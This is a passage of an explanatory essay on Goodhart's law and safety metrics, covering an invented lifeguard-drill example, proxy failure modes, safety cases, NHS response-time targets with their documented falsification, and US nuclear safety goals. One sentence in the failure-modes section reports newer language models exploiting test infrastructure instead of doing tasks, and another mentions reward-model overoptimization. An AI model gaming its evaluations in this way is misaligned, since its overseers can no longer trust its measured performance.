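# Turning qualitative safety objectives into metrics without making the metrics targets

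## From safety objectives to measurements: the basic concepts

A safety objective describes in words how safe a system should be. Examples are "no significant additional risk to the public" and "as safe as a careful and competent driver". Hospitals, nuclear regulators, carmakers and AI companies all use such objectives, but none of them can check one directly. An inspector told only to check for "no significant additional risk" does not know what to count, over what period, or how much would be too much. Someone therefore has to choose a quantity that can be counted and set a level for it. The usefulness of the resulting check depends largely on how well that quantity represents the objective.

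Safety objectives are hard to turn into metrics for two reasons. Grave harms are rare, so a count of them can take decades to become informative. And a number tends to become a less accurate measure once pay or permission depends on it, which is roughly Goodhart's law. In response, some people who work on safety want binding numerical thresholds, because a number fixed in advance is hard to argue away later. Others want reasoned judgement with numbers as one input, because they expect organisations to meet any fixed number and miss the objective behind it.

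### The chain from objective to review

Suppose a town council's safety objective for its swimming pool is that no swimmer should come to serious harm that attentive lifeguards could have prevented.

The council now needs an indicator (also called a metric), a measured quantity that it can take as a sign of whether the pool meets the objective. The obvious candidate is the number of drownings. This is a lagging indicator, one that counts harm after it has occurred. At a single pool it is zero in nearly every year, whether or not the guards are attentive, so the manager adds a leading indicator, which measures conditions that come before harm. Twenty times a month, without warning, she puts a weighted manikin in the water and times how long a guard takes to reach it. Her indicator is the share of drills in which a guard arrives within 30 seconds. That share is a proxy, a measurable quantity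 that stands in for attentiveness, which nobody can measure directly.

The service level is the value that the pool commits to meeting over a stated period, in this case 90% of each month's drills. The council also sets a threshold, a value whose crossing triggers an agreed response. If the figure falls below 80%, the deep end closes until the guards have retrained. Agreeing on the response beforehand matters because a manager with a bad figure on a hot, busy Saturday in August will find reasons why that month does not count.

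The gap between the two levels also reduces closures caused by chance. With only twenty drills a month, guards who arrive in time nine times out of ten on average will still fall below 80% in about one month in 23 by chance. If the threshold were 90%, the deep end would close in about one month in three, and the staff would soon stop taking the threshold seriously.

The last link is the council's review of all of this every winter. The fixed interval between reviews is called the review cycle. The council may find that 30 seconds was a guess and that medical advice now favours 20. It may also find that the drill times bear no relation to how the guards handled last summer's two real rescues, in which case the indicator needs replacing. The objective itself may have to change, for instance if the pool starts sessions for toddlers.

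### Indicator, threshold and target

An indicator is the quantity being measured, such as the share of drills completed in time. A threshold is a value of the indicator at which people have agreed to act. A target is a value that people are rewarded for reaching or penalised for missing, or that a training procedure pushes a system to reach. The same value, such as 80 per cent, can be a threshold one year and a target the next, even if the drills are run and timed in the same way.

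A threshold becomes a target when something people want depends on meeting it. The council may promise the manager a bonus for every month at or above the agreed figure. A local newspaper may rank pools by that figure, so that her reputation depends on it. Or the council may let the pool open for the summer only if the spring's results are good enough, just as an AI developer may be allowed to release a model only if its test scores meet a set threshold. Training can turn a measure into a target even when nobody is seeking a reward. Suppose the pool buys camera software that sounds an alarm when a swimmer is drowning, and the vendor tunes it automatically to score well on a library of test clips. The tuning procedure keeps whatever adjustments raise the score, and some of those will exploit quirks of the clips.

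The reported number then changes in a fairly mechanical way. Hood and Piotrowska describe it for categories of government spending in *Goodhart’s Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*, and their reasoning applies here too. While nobody gains by misreporting, the reported and true values are likely to agree. Once there is a reward, the reported value shifts in the rewarded direction. Any later change in the figure combines a change in the true value with a change in reporting, and an outsider can't separate the two. Suppose the pool scored 82% before the bonus and 91% after it. The guards may have improved, or the drills may have moved to quiet mornings, or the stopwatch may now start only when the manikin touches the bottom. If the bonus dates from the first drill, there is no clean baseline, and a later increase in the bonus upsets the comparison again.

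Gaming a metric does not have to involve fraud. Hood and Piotrowska reserve the word "gaming" for conduct that is not clearly illegal, is not clearly for personal gain, and concerns how people calculate the numbers. Their stock example is a Soviet cartoon, perhaps apocryphal, in which a nail factory meets its annual tonnage target by making one gigantic nail, without breaking any rule or faking its output.

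The pool's threshold was a bit of a target even before anyone mentioned a bonus, though. Closing the deep end costs ticket money, so the manager already had a motive to stay above 80%. This is a problem for anyone who wants thresholds without targets, because a response strong enough to protect swimmers is usually one that somebody would like to avoid.

### Where Goodhart's law comes from

Goodhart's law began in monetary policy. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls working as an economist at the Bank of England, where he helped estimate how the amount of money people hold is related to their incomes and interest rates. The estimates, which the Bank published in 1970, looked quite stable. The Bank made broad money, which includes interest-bearing bank deposits, its main gauge of monetary conditions and used the estimates as one argument for dropping direct limits on bank lending. In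 1972 and 1973, broad money grew far faster than the estimates predicted. Similar equations failed in most developed countries in those years, and the equation for the central bank's preferred measure of money almost always failed worst. In Britain, the equation for the narrower measure, which the Bank had not picked, kept working.

Goodhart turned this into what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the original wording, which says that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control purposes. Nobody in the original case was trying to fool the Bank of England. By Goodhart's account, the new rules encouraged banks to compete for deposits by offering better interest rates, until some borrowers could arguably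 profit by redepositing their loans. His critics blamed loose monetary policy instead.

The psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar view from studying social programmes, arguably first. According to a note in the reprint, Campbell (1976), in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, he had presented a version in Hungary in May 1974. His law, usually cited from the journal version, Campbell (1979), is that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator for its decisions, the stronger the pressures to corrupt the indicator, and the more likely the indicator is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The second part goes beyond Goodhart. At the pool, it would mean that guards watch for manikins instead of swimmers, so the drills have made the pool more dangerous.

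The best-known version is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an essay on audit in British universities, and she took the idea from the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin. Her version is the catchiest but also the least careful, because it omits Goodhart's "will tend to". A simple model shows why those words matter.

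### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant divide the failures by mechanism into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial modes. The first two require only selection, as when a regulator accepts only cases that score above a cut-off. The causal mode requires the regulator to intervene, and the adversarial mode requires a second party with its own aims.

Regressional failure is the effect of luck. Suppose a region has a great many pools and wants to copy the rota of one with an outstanding drill score. Write G for how attentive a pool's guards really are, on a scale where the average pool has 0 and the variance is 1. Write N for everything else that affected the month's drills, such as who was on shift and where the manikin sank, and let N also be normal with mean 0 and variance 1, independent of G. The score is

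M = G + N.

Take a pool with a score of 2. G and N have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way, so on average each supplies half of it. The expected value of G is therefore 1, and the other 1 is luck. The general formula for normal variables with mean 0 is

expected G, given M = m: m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(N)),

which here gives 2 × 1/2 = 1. There is a spread around that figure, with a variance of 1/2, so about 8% of the pools that score exactly 2 have guards who are worse than average. More measurement helps. If the score is an average over four months with independent luck, the variance of N falls to 1/4 and a score of 2 points to an expected G of 1.6.

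Manheim and Garrabrant call this mode unavoidable, since any inexact metric picks up noise along with the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of agents that are part of their own environment, treats it as the easiest to overcome by applying Bayes' rule, which in this case means halving the score. Its example is drafting basketball players on height alone. The two claims are compatible, because halving gives a realistic estimate of how good the pool is but doesn't change the ranking when every pool has the same amount of noise, so the region still copies the same rota.

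In this model the measure is still useful. A pool with a score of 2 can be expected to be better than one with a score of 0, though the score exaggerates the difference. This depends on the noise being normally distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes the same sum of goal and noise with other distributions. When the noise follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, enormous errors are uncommon but not vanishingly rare, and the correlation between score and goal becomes negative among the top scores. For example, if clerks occasionally misplace a decimal point in the drill logs, the fastest recorded rescue in the region is probably a clerical error.

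Extremal failure happens when optimising a proxy pushes a system outside the range in which anyone has observed the proxy's relation to the goal. Within a pool's normal operating range, more chlorine means fewer infections, so the chlorine reading is a fair proxy for safe water. But a manager who tries to get the highest possible reading will leave swimmers with burning eyes and sore lungs. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. The assumed relation may have been too simple all along, like a straight line drawn through readings from a narrow range, or the world may work differently past some boundary. Their example of the second is wind gauges that read too low above their design limit, so that recorded wind speed stops tracking damage in the most severe storms. *Embedded Agency* describes extremal failure as harder to anticipate than regressional failure, because the behaviour changes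 sharply as optimisation gets stronger.

In the causal mode, the regulator's own action breaks the link. Fast drill times used to be a sign of experience, which also helps a guard notice a swimmer who is going under quietly. The manager, meaning well, has her staff practise sprinting to the manikin. Their times improve, but they get no better at noticing swimmers in trouble. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this can happen even to a regulator who understands the original relation perfectly. For example, a planner with a flawless map of the winds can still build so many windmills in one place that the wind there drops. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an AI example. If informative answers tend to be long, a scoring model may learn to favour length, and selecting on its scores then yields longer answers that are no better.

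Adversarial failure requires someone else with different goals. Once the bonus is in place, a shift leader who shares in it texts the guards ten minutes before each drill. Manheim and Garrabrant name this kind of case after a story they treat with some caution, in which people in colonial India supposedly bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. Adversarial failure can also occur without a reward from the regulator. If a firm that supplies guards to several pools wants to keep its contracts and knows which figure the council will look at, it can send its strongest swimmers in the month of the inspection. AI systems can play the same role. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* judged the models of its day too weak for such strategies, but *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies on the evaluation and safety of language models, cites a report of newer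 models that exploited the test infrastructure instead of doing the task.

Ulurmak and Kurban also caution against inferring the failure mode from the symptom. Luck, sprint practice or text messages could each explain why a drill score has risen while real rescues have got no better, and each calls for a different remedy. A lucky score will fall back when the manager repeats the drills next month. An outside assessor who arrives unannounced will expose the text messages, and one who also brings a different dummy and puts it somewhere awkward will expose the sprint practice.

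### What a clean record proves

The council could try to avoid proxies altogether and count only failures that matter. Suppose that in 100 drills over five months the guards were sometimes slow but never missed the manikin completely. That record would not prove that they never will.

If the chance of a complete miss is p in each drill and the drills are independent, the chance of no misses in n drills is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which so clean a run would turn up only one time in twenty:

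(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.0, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. So p is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. After 100 drills without a miss, the bound is 3%, so guards who would miss three of every hundred drowning swimmers could still have produced this record. One miss in n drills would raise the bound to about 4.7/n.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failure | Time at 20 drills a month |
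|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 15 months |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 12.5 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 125 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 12,500 years |

These figures are favourable because they assume that the drills are independent, that the guards stay the same over the whole period and that a manikin on a Tuesday morning resembles a child on a crowded Sunday. If a shift leader warns the guards by phone, the calculation no longer holds, because the trials then measure how guards behave when they know that a drill is coming.

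For rare harms, then, the lagging indicator is close to useless over any period in which the council must make a decision. The council has to rely on leading indicators, which produce data every month but are proxies and so are open to all four kinds of failure. It cannot escape Goodhart's law by counting only the harms themselves, because too few occur.

### Claim, argument and evidence

The council can ask the manager to explain why her numbers should reassure anyone. A safety case is the formal version of that explanation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Safety cases spread through industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on the older practice of checking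 a design against a list of rules. Unlike that practice, a safety case has to be about the outcome. "The pool meets the building code" and "the guards have passed the course" are therefore not safety cases, although both might serve as evidence in one.

In its simplest form it has three parts. The claim is what the manager wants the council to accept, which is that the pool is safe enough for up to 150 swimmers with three guards on duty. The argument breaks this into smaller claims that together imply it, for example that a guard will notice any swimmer in trouble and that a guard will then arrive in time. The evidence supports each smaller claim. A survey of sightlines from the guards' chairs supports the first, and the drill log supports the second. In the argument, the manager also has to explain why a drill with a manikin is a fair test of a real emergency, and a reviewer who knows about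 Goodhart's law would check that explanation first.

Such cases can have to meet very strict limits. In an illustrative example from Buhl and colleagues, the risk from an AI system is unacceptable if its chance of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is one in ten million per year or higher. By the rule of three, it would take about 30 million years of operation without such an event to support a claim that the risk is below this limit. Running 30 million copies for one year would not be equivalent, because copies of one system share their faults and so are not independent trials. The case therefore has to rest almost entirely on argument and on evidence about things other than the harm itself.

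Safety cases are popular, but Buhl and colleagues report that there is little empirical evidence on whether they work. Most practitioners consider them effective, while critics see a false sense of assurance. One advantage is that the system is presumed unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. An indicator can maintain that presumption after approval if its threshold is tied to a particular claim, as with the safety performance indicators in UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles. If the pool's drill figure drops below 80% in July, the claim that a guard will arrive in time is no longer supported, and the council has no grounds for treating the deep end as safe until the manager restores that support.

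## English emergency care: response times as targets

The safety objective in emergency care is for an ambulance to reach a person in danger soon enough to help, and for a hospital to treat them before they get worse. England's National Health Service (NHS) turned this into two service levels. Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening calls within 8 minutes, and emergency departments had to deal with nearly every patient within four hours. In the early 2000s the government made managers' careers depend on both numbers, which turned them into targets. Some staff then falsified records. The four-hour limit probably also saved lives, so this is a harder case than the usual examples of Goodhart's law.

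### Two limits and the penalties for missing them

Under national standards from 1974, ambulances had to reach half of all emergency calls within 7 minutes in metropolitan areas and within 8 minutes elsewhere. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) describes how a 1996 review led English services to sort calls by urgency. Calls that might be immediately life-threatening were classed as Category A, and the government wanted ambulances to reach 75% of them within 8 minutes by March 2001.

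The medical case for speed rested on cardiac arrest. A Scottish study that Bevan and Hamblin cite found that only 6% of patients whom crews had reached within 14 minutes survived to leave hospital. It estimated that 8% to 10% would have survived if crews had arrived in 8 or 5 minutes. Earlier is therefore better, but 8 minutes is not a clinical threshold, and a category A call may not be a cardiac arrest.

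The four-hour limit came into force in 2004. It required hospitals to discharge, admit or transfer 98% of emergency patients within that time, and the government later cut the requirement to 95%, according to *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research.

The penalties came through star ratings, which ran from 2001 to 2005 and covered ambulance services from 2002. Every NHS trust (an organisation that runs hospitals or ambulance services) got between zero and three stars, based mostly on a few key targets. An ambulance trust that reached 65% to 74% of category A calls in time got two penalty points. Below 65% it got six, enough for zero stars. The government publicly named zero-star trusts as failing, and their chief executives could lose their jobs, as six of the first twelve at zero-star hospitals did. Three stars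 brought public praise and more freedom from oversight. The penalties fell on managers, so any benefit to patients depended on what the managers did next, whereas closing the deep end of the imaginary swimming pool after a bad figure protected swimmers directly.

Bevan and Hamblin report that three of England's 32 ambulance trusts met the 8-minute target in 2000–01, and 26 of 31 met it in 2004–05. Wales had the same target for the same year but published no ranking. Its service never met the target, and the Welsh government lowered the required share to 65% and then to 60%, which the service also missed. Improvement within England also followed the ratings closely. The star ratings did not depend on reaching less urgent calls within 8 minutes, and in each of the five years exactly one trust reached 75% of those calls in that time.

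### How inspectors and auditors found the false times

In July 2002, a health minister answering a parliamentary question about ambulance data said his department had "no evidence" of inaccuracy (Hansard). The next month, inspectors from the Commission for Health Improvement, then the NHS inspectorate, began visiting ambulance trusts. At one trust they found that staff had "corrected" response times of more than 8 minutes to less than 8. They then reanalysed the national data and concluded that about a third of trusts had done the same.

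The method was simple enough to use on almost any measure with a cut-off. If a trust records its times honestly, a chart of calls by response time slopes down unevenly through the 8-minute mark, with no jump there. *What's measured is what matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006), the best-known study of these targets, shows such a curve beside one from a trust with a spike at 8 minutes and a shortage of calls just after it. To check that a drop was more than chance, the inspectors fitted a line to the number of calls at each recorded time from 7:01 to 8:00, extended it over the next minute, and compared the predicted number of calls with the recorded one. Bevan and Hamblin, one of whom had done this analysis for the inspectors, report that most of the suspicious cases fell outside the 95% prediction interval. Because the altered calls are recorded in the same minute used to fit the line, the test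 is better at detecting tampering than at measuring its extent.

One trust's chart showed rounding rather than manipulation, with a spike at every whole minute because staff were writing down times by hand. While the inspections were under way, The Independent's *Ambulance trusts 'give false 999 figures'* reported that the inspectors could not tell fiddling from bad record-keeping. Public Finance's *Ambulance trusts fudge response data* (2003) reports that the inspectors eventually blamed a mixture of loose guidelines, poor understanding of the software, over-simple targets and fear of failure, and puts the gain in recorded performance at between 2% and 6%.

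A clock that starts late is harder to detect. If the control room starts timing a minute after the call comes in, every recorded time falls by a minute, but the curve stays smooth, so there is no jump at 8 minutes to find. This kind of misreporting came to light in 2006, after whistle-blowers at one trust contacted the NHS counter-fraud service and the Department of Health audited all 31 trusts and found that six had misreported. In four areas, according to Public Finance's *Trusts misreported response times* (2006), either someone had set the system to start the clock only after a detailed diagnosis, or the servers' clocks did not agree.

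The same audit found that staff in three areas had changed the category of calls after the job was over to suit the ambulance's response time, so a late response to a life-threatening emergency could become an on-time response to something milder. Staff at many trusts had alleged this to the earlier inspectors, who found hard evidence of it only once. Trusts decided for themselves what counted as category A, and Bevan and Hood report that its share of emergency calls ranged from under 10% at some trusts to over 50% at others. Patients' conditions can't plausibly vary that much between counties, so the difference might have prompted a closer look.

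Some trusts kept altering response times after the practice was exposed. At least three of the six trusts in the 2006 audit had already altered times in 2002–03. The former Wiltshire service, which the inspectors had counted among the worst offenders, changed nearly 600 category A times by hand between April 2005 and July 2006, after at least two changes of leadership. The Department of Health got software suppliers to stop trusts from altering their own control-room systems only after this.

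Bevan and Hood cite reports from inspectors and surveys of doctors showing that some hospitals brought extra staff into emergency departments and cancelled operations during the weeks when waiting times were measured. Some made patients wait in ambulances outside until the department was sure it could see them within four hours, which kept those ambulances from answering other calls. In 2004–05, official figures showed that 96% of patients were seen within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a national survey said they had been. People misjudge how long they waited, but an error that large in one direction would be surprising.

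Much of this is what Manheim and Garrabrant call adversarial failure, and it went on partly because nobody audited the data systematically. Bevan and Hood call this the "audit hole" and conclude that nobody could say how much of the reported improvement was real. They mention the suspicion that ministers who wanted good news preferred not to check. They recommend independent data audits, in-person visits, and some unpredictability about what assessors will check and when. They do not recommend scrapping targets, because the alternatives also have well-known failings.

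### Evidence that the targets helped patients

Inspectors estimated that even the most dramatic corrections to recorded response times raised an ambulance trust's performance by at most 6%, while performance against the target had risen by up to 20% since 1999. Bevan and Hamblin conclude that much of the improvement was genuine. Their conclusion is persuasive for times that staff altered by hand, but the estimate doesn't cover clocks that were started late or calls that were reclassified.

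The evidence for hospitals is better because economists could compare England with Scotland, which had shared England's health policy until 1999 and did not adopt its target regime. In 2001 the English government set a maximum wait of 18 months for planned operations, then cut it in steps to six months by the end of 2005. In *Incentives and targets in hospital care*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2010) measured how waits changed in England after the policy began and subtracted the change in Scotland over the same period. If waits in the two countries would otherwise have moved in parallel, the difference is the effect of the targets.

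The published article concludes that the targets shortened waits without diverting effort from less closely watched care and without harming patients' health on leaving hospital. The detailed estimates here come from the working paper, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*:

| Outcome | Change in England relative to Scotland |
|---|---|
| Mean wait | 13 days shorter |
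| 90th percentile of waits | 55 days shorter |
| Planned admissions | about 11% more |
| Emergency admissions | no significant change |
| Deaths within 30 days, all admissions | 0.33 percentage points lower |
| Deaths within 30 days, heart attack admissions | 2.1 percentage points lower |

The fall in deaths is large compared with average death rates of 1.7% for all admissions and 15.8% for heart attacks, and is evidence against the idea that hospitals shortened the waiting list by neglecting sicker patients. A second comparison, within England, ranked hospitals by the share of waiting patients who would breach the limit unless treated that quarter. A rise of one percentage point in that share led to just under 1% more admissions, which is what the government wanted. It also led to about 2% more suspensions from the waiting list and nearly 3% more removals, and suspended and removed patients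 did not count towards the target.

Propper and colleagues consider the suspensions and removals probably harmless, since death rates did not rise, but they admit that their measures are crude and cover only patients whom hospitals treated. Bevan and Hood describe a major hospital that met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. As a result, 25 patients lost their sight over two years, and that is probably an undercount. Death rates would not reflect this harm. The average patient may therefore have gained even though some patients outside the measure were seriously harmed.

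Funding is a possible confounder, because English hospitals received extra money along with their targets. The fall in waits remains after controlling for spending and staffing, although generous funding may have made it easier to reorganise. *Naming & Shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) compares England with Wales. The two countries had similar policies, hospitals and resources until 2001, and afterwards differed mainly in what happened to hospitals that missed their targets. According to Propper and colleagues, this study also found that targets cut waits.

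*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023) estimates the effects of the four-hour limit from the surge of patients who leave emergency departments just before four hours, a pattern economists call bunching. It uses the parts of the distribution that the limit does not disturb to estimate what the whole curve would look like without the limit, then compares that estimate with the actual curve. The limit cut the time that affected patients spent in the department by 21 minutes. It also distorted medical decisions, since doctors treated patients more intensively and admitted more of them, but mortality fell by 14%.

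On VoxEU, a site where economists summarise their research, the same three economists compare groups of patients and find that mortality fell more in groups whose waits fell more, but not in groups whose admissions rose more. They say this comparison is not causal, but it gives more support to the simpler explanation that long waits in a crowded department are dangerous than to the idea that the extra admissions saved those lives.

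Bevan and Hood had listed the same cluster of departures just before four hours as a form of gaming. The cluster looks the same on a chart whether a nurse moves a patient at 3 hours 55 minutes or a clerk types 3:55 for a patient who left at 4:20. Mortality data can help distinguish the two, because there would be little reason for deaths to fall along with the recorded times if those times were merely false. The bunching estimate still depends on a guess at how the curve would have looked without the limit, but I would not dismiss it as a product of falsified times.

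### Replacing the 8-minute measure

Ambulance services still had an 8-minute target after star ratings ended. In 2009–10 they reached 74.3% of category A calls in time, and the National Audit Office's *Transforming NHS ambulance services* (2011) gives a range across services of only 70.8% to 78.3%. By then the clock started when the call connected to the control room, so services could no longer start it late. But time was now running before anyone knew what was wrong with the patient, so the safest way for a controller to meet the target was to send one or more vehicles immediately and stand down any that turned out not to be needed. According to the National Audit Office, this led to millions of unnecessary ambulance journeys. The target also applied to far more patients than the seriously ill people the government had intended it for.

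NHS England began the Ambulance Response Programme in 2015 to deal with this. Its first change gave call handlers up to four minutes to find out what was wrong before the clock started, except where a call already sounded immediately life-threatening. In 2016 three services, in Yorkshire, the South West and the West Midlands, also tried out new call categories. University researchers evaluated the pilots, which were not randomised. Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* reports that their verdict was positive, and that the medical director of NHS England expected the changes to end "the culture of hitting the target but missing the point". The programme also set some targets that spanned organisations, including one that 90% of stroke patients should have a first brain scan or clot-dissolving treatment within 180 minutes of the emergency call. This is closer to what a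 stroke patient needs than the arrival of a vehicle.

The standards that followed in 2017 have no single cut-off:

| Category | Mean response | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 1: life-threatening, such as cardiac arrest | 7 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 2: emergency, such as stroke | 18 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 3: urgent | none | 120 minutes |
| 4: less urgent | none | 180 minutes |

The 90th percentile is the time within which crews reach nine in ten patients. Separate standards for each category make it harder for a service to look good on the most serious calls by neglecting other patients, as it could under the old ratings.

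### Ten invented calls

Suppose that a small service has two ambulances and receives ten life-threatening calls, eight from a town and two from distant villages. It can keep both ambulances in town or station one near the villages. The response times, in minutes, might be these:

| | Both in town | One near the villages |
|---|---|---|
| Response times | 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 26, 40 | 5, 6, 7, 7, 7, 9, 9, 9, 10, 11 |
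| Within 8 minutes | 80% | 50% |
| Mean | 12 | 8 |
| 90th percentile (ninth of ten) | 26 | 10 |

With a target of 75% within 8 minutes, the manager scores best by keeping both ambulances in town and letting the villagers wait. Once a call has passed 8 minutes, the score is the same whether the crew takes 9 minutes or 40. Inspectors had heard allegations that some trusts moved ambulances out of rural areas for this reason. The second arrangement does better on both the mean and the 90th percentile. A minute saved on a late call lowers the mean as much as a minute saved on a quick one.

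Slightly altering the recorded times also improves the new measures less than the old one. If a clerk in the second arrangement changes the three 9s to 8s, the share within 8 minutes rises from 50% to 80%, but the mean falls only from 8 to 7.7 and the 90th percentile stays at 10. Starting the clock one minute late on every call, however, still lowers the mean to exactly 7, which meets the category 1 standard without any ambulance moving faster.

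Neither of the new measures, the mean and the 90th percentile, would be enough alone. If the villager who waited 40 minutes had waited 90, the mean would have risen from 12 minutes to 17, but the 90th percentile would still have been 26. In a service with thousands of calls, one such wait would barely change the mean either. The mean can also stay low despite a group of long waits if there are many short ones, and the 90th percentile is included to detect this.

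### Standards and performance in 2025 and 2026

The 2017 ambulance standards and the 95% level for the four-hour limit still apply, but the NHS has been missing both. The mean response to category 2 calls, which include most strokes and heart attacks, was about 35 minutes in 2024–25, nearly twice the standard. Emergency departments dealt with about 75% of patients within four hours in March 2025.

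NHS England therefore sets interim targets that are easier to meet than its standards. For 2025–26 it asked for a mean category 2 ambulance response time of 30 minutes, and for 78% of emergency patients to wait no longer than four hours by March 2026. For 2026–27 it asked for 25 minutes, and for 82% by March 2027. Wales similarly eased its target in 2004, when it cut the share of calls that ambulances had to reach within 8 minutes to 65%. An achievable interim target may motivate staff better than a standard that everyone expects to miss, but a hospital can now meet its target for the year while more than one patient in six waits longer than four hours.

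## American nuclear power: from safety goals to numerical measures

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American reactors, has to judge how well plants prevent an accident that almost never happens. It has far fewer events to measure than English ambulance services, which had thousands of calls a month to time, so it relies heavily on calculated risks. In 1986 it adopted two qualitative safety goals and attached numbers to them, but for existing plants it treats those numbers as aims, not limits. Since 2000 it has used a separate system of indicators and inspections to decide how closely to watch each plant.

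### Two goals in words and two in numbers

A 1954 law required "adequate protection" of the public from nuclear hazards without defining the term. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in 2025, describes how regulators worked for two decades without saying how much risk they were accepting. They had no method for calculating it until 1975. After the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in 1979, a presidential commission urged the NRC to explain what it was aiming for. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards proposed trial numbers in 1980. The NRC then tested a draft policy for two years from 1983, without using it in licensing decisions, and issued the final version in August 1986.

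The policy's first goal is that people should "bear no significant additional risk to life and health" from nuclear plants. The second is that the risk to society should be comparable to or lower than that of other ways of generating electricity, and should not add significantly to other societal risks. Both are safety objectives in the sense used so far, although the NRC uses the word "objectives" for the numbers that came next:

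- For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents.
- For people living within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

The commissioners chose the 0.1% by judgment rather than calculation, considering it low enough that people near a plant would have no special reason to worry. They added that a somewhat higher risk would not necessarily be significant, so the figure isn't a boundary between safe and unsafe.

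The choice of distance also affected the calculated risk. The 1983 draft averaged the cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles, an area 25 times as large as the area within ten miles. If people were spread evenly and only those within ten miles faced any risk, averaging over 50 miles instead of ten would make the plant look 25 times safer without any change to the reactor.

The numbers also leave out parts of the goals. The second goal concerns society, but the cancer objective is an average risk per person, so a plant with a million neighbours scores the same as one with a thousand if each neighbour faces the same risk. Neither number covers contaminated land. NRC staff pointed this out in 1997, citing Chernobyl, and again in 2000, when they advised against a new goal partly because the tools for predicting contamination were weak. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the commissioners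 reconsidered the economic damage from accidents and decided only to update their guidance on cost-benefit analysis.

### From health risks to core damage

To check a health objective directly, an analyst has to model the accident, the escape of radioactive material, the weather, the evacuation and the doses people receive. Engineers usually stop earlier and calculate one of two surrogates for the health risk. Core damage frequency is the expected number, per year of reactor operation, of accidents that severely damage the fuel. Large early release frequency counts only those in which a large amount of radioactive material escapes before people nearby can evacuate.

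Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp (2026), in *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment*, give the annual figures that analysts usually use for the two health objectives. Dividing each by 0.1% recovers the everyday risk behind it, and dividing it by the surrogate's benchmark shows how deadly an accident can be before the surrogate stops being good enough:

| | Prompt death | Cancer death |
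|---|---|---|
| Annual risk from other causes | 5 in 10,000 | 2 in 1,000 |
| Health objective (0.1% of that) | 5 in 10 million | 2 in 1 million |
| Surrogate and its benchmark, per reactor-year | large early release, 1 in 100,000 | core damage, 1 in 10,000 |
| Highest acceptable chance of death for an average neighbour, given the accident | 5% | 2% |

The last row comes from a simple product:

risk of death = frequency of the accident × chance of death given the accident.

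For prompt deaths, 0.0000005 ÷ 0.00001 = 0.05, so a plant that just meets the release benchmark also meets the health objective if a large early release would give an average neighbour no more than a 1 in 20 chance of prompt death. NRC staff derived the benchmark from the health objective, using existing risk studies. For cancer, 0.000002 ÷ 0.0001 = 0.02, so the chance that a core melt would give an average neighbour a fatal cancer can be no more than 2%. The real chance is probably well below that at most plants, because a working containment building keeps most of the radioactive material in even when the core melts.

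Each step adds assumptions. Comparing reactor risk with everyday risk assumes that a small addition to a familiar danger is acceptable. It also makes the objective depend on risks unrelated to reactors, so the prompt-death objective would become easier to meet if more Americans died in car crashes. The surrogates also depend on sites resembling those in the risk studies. A plant with most of its neighbours downwind could meet the release benchmark and still miss the health objective.

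The frequencies come from probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks an accident into a chain of failures and multiplies their probabilities. Suppose a plant loses grid power once in 20 years, both its backup generators fail to start one time in 1,000, and crews fail to restore power in time in one case out of ten. This chain gives 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.1, or 5 core damage accidents per million years. Analysts add up many such chains. But if a bad batch of fuel can stop both generators at once, the chance of a double failure might be 1 in 100. The chain would then contribute 50 accidents per million years, which is half the core damage benchmark by itself. The total also leaves out any chain that analysts haven't thought of.

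Operating experience is too short to correct such errors. By the rule of three, supporting a claim that core damage frequency is below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year would require about 30,000 reactor-years without core damage. The United States, with 95 reactors, would need more than 300 years to accumulate them.

A surrogate can also be stricter than the goal it stands for. In 1986 the commissioners suggested that a "large release" should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, and then asked staff to define "large". One candidate was a release big enough to kill one person outside the plant. If 1,000 people lived within a mile and such a release killed one of them, the average person's annual risk would be one in a million times one in 1,000, or one in a billion, which is 500 times lower than the health objective allows. Staff concluded that any definition would be several orders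 of magnitude too strict, and the commissioners ended the work in 1993.

### The dispute over core damage frequency

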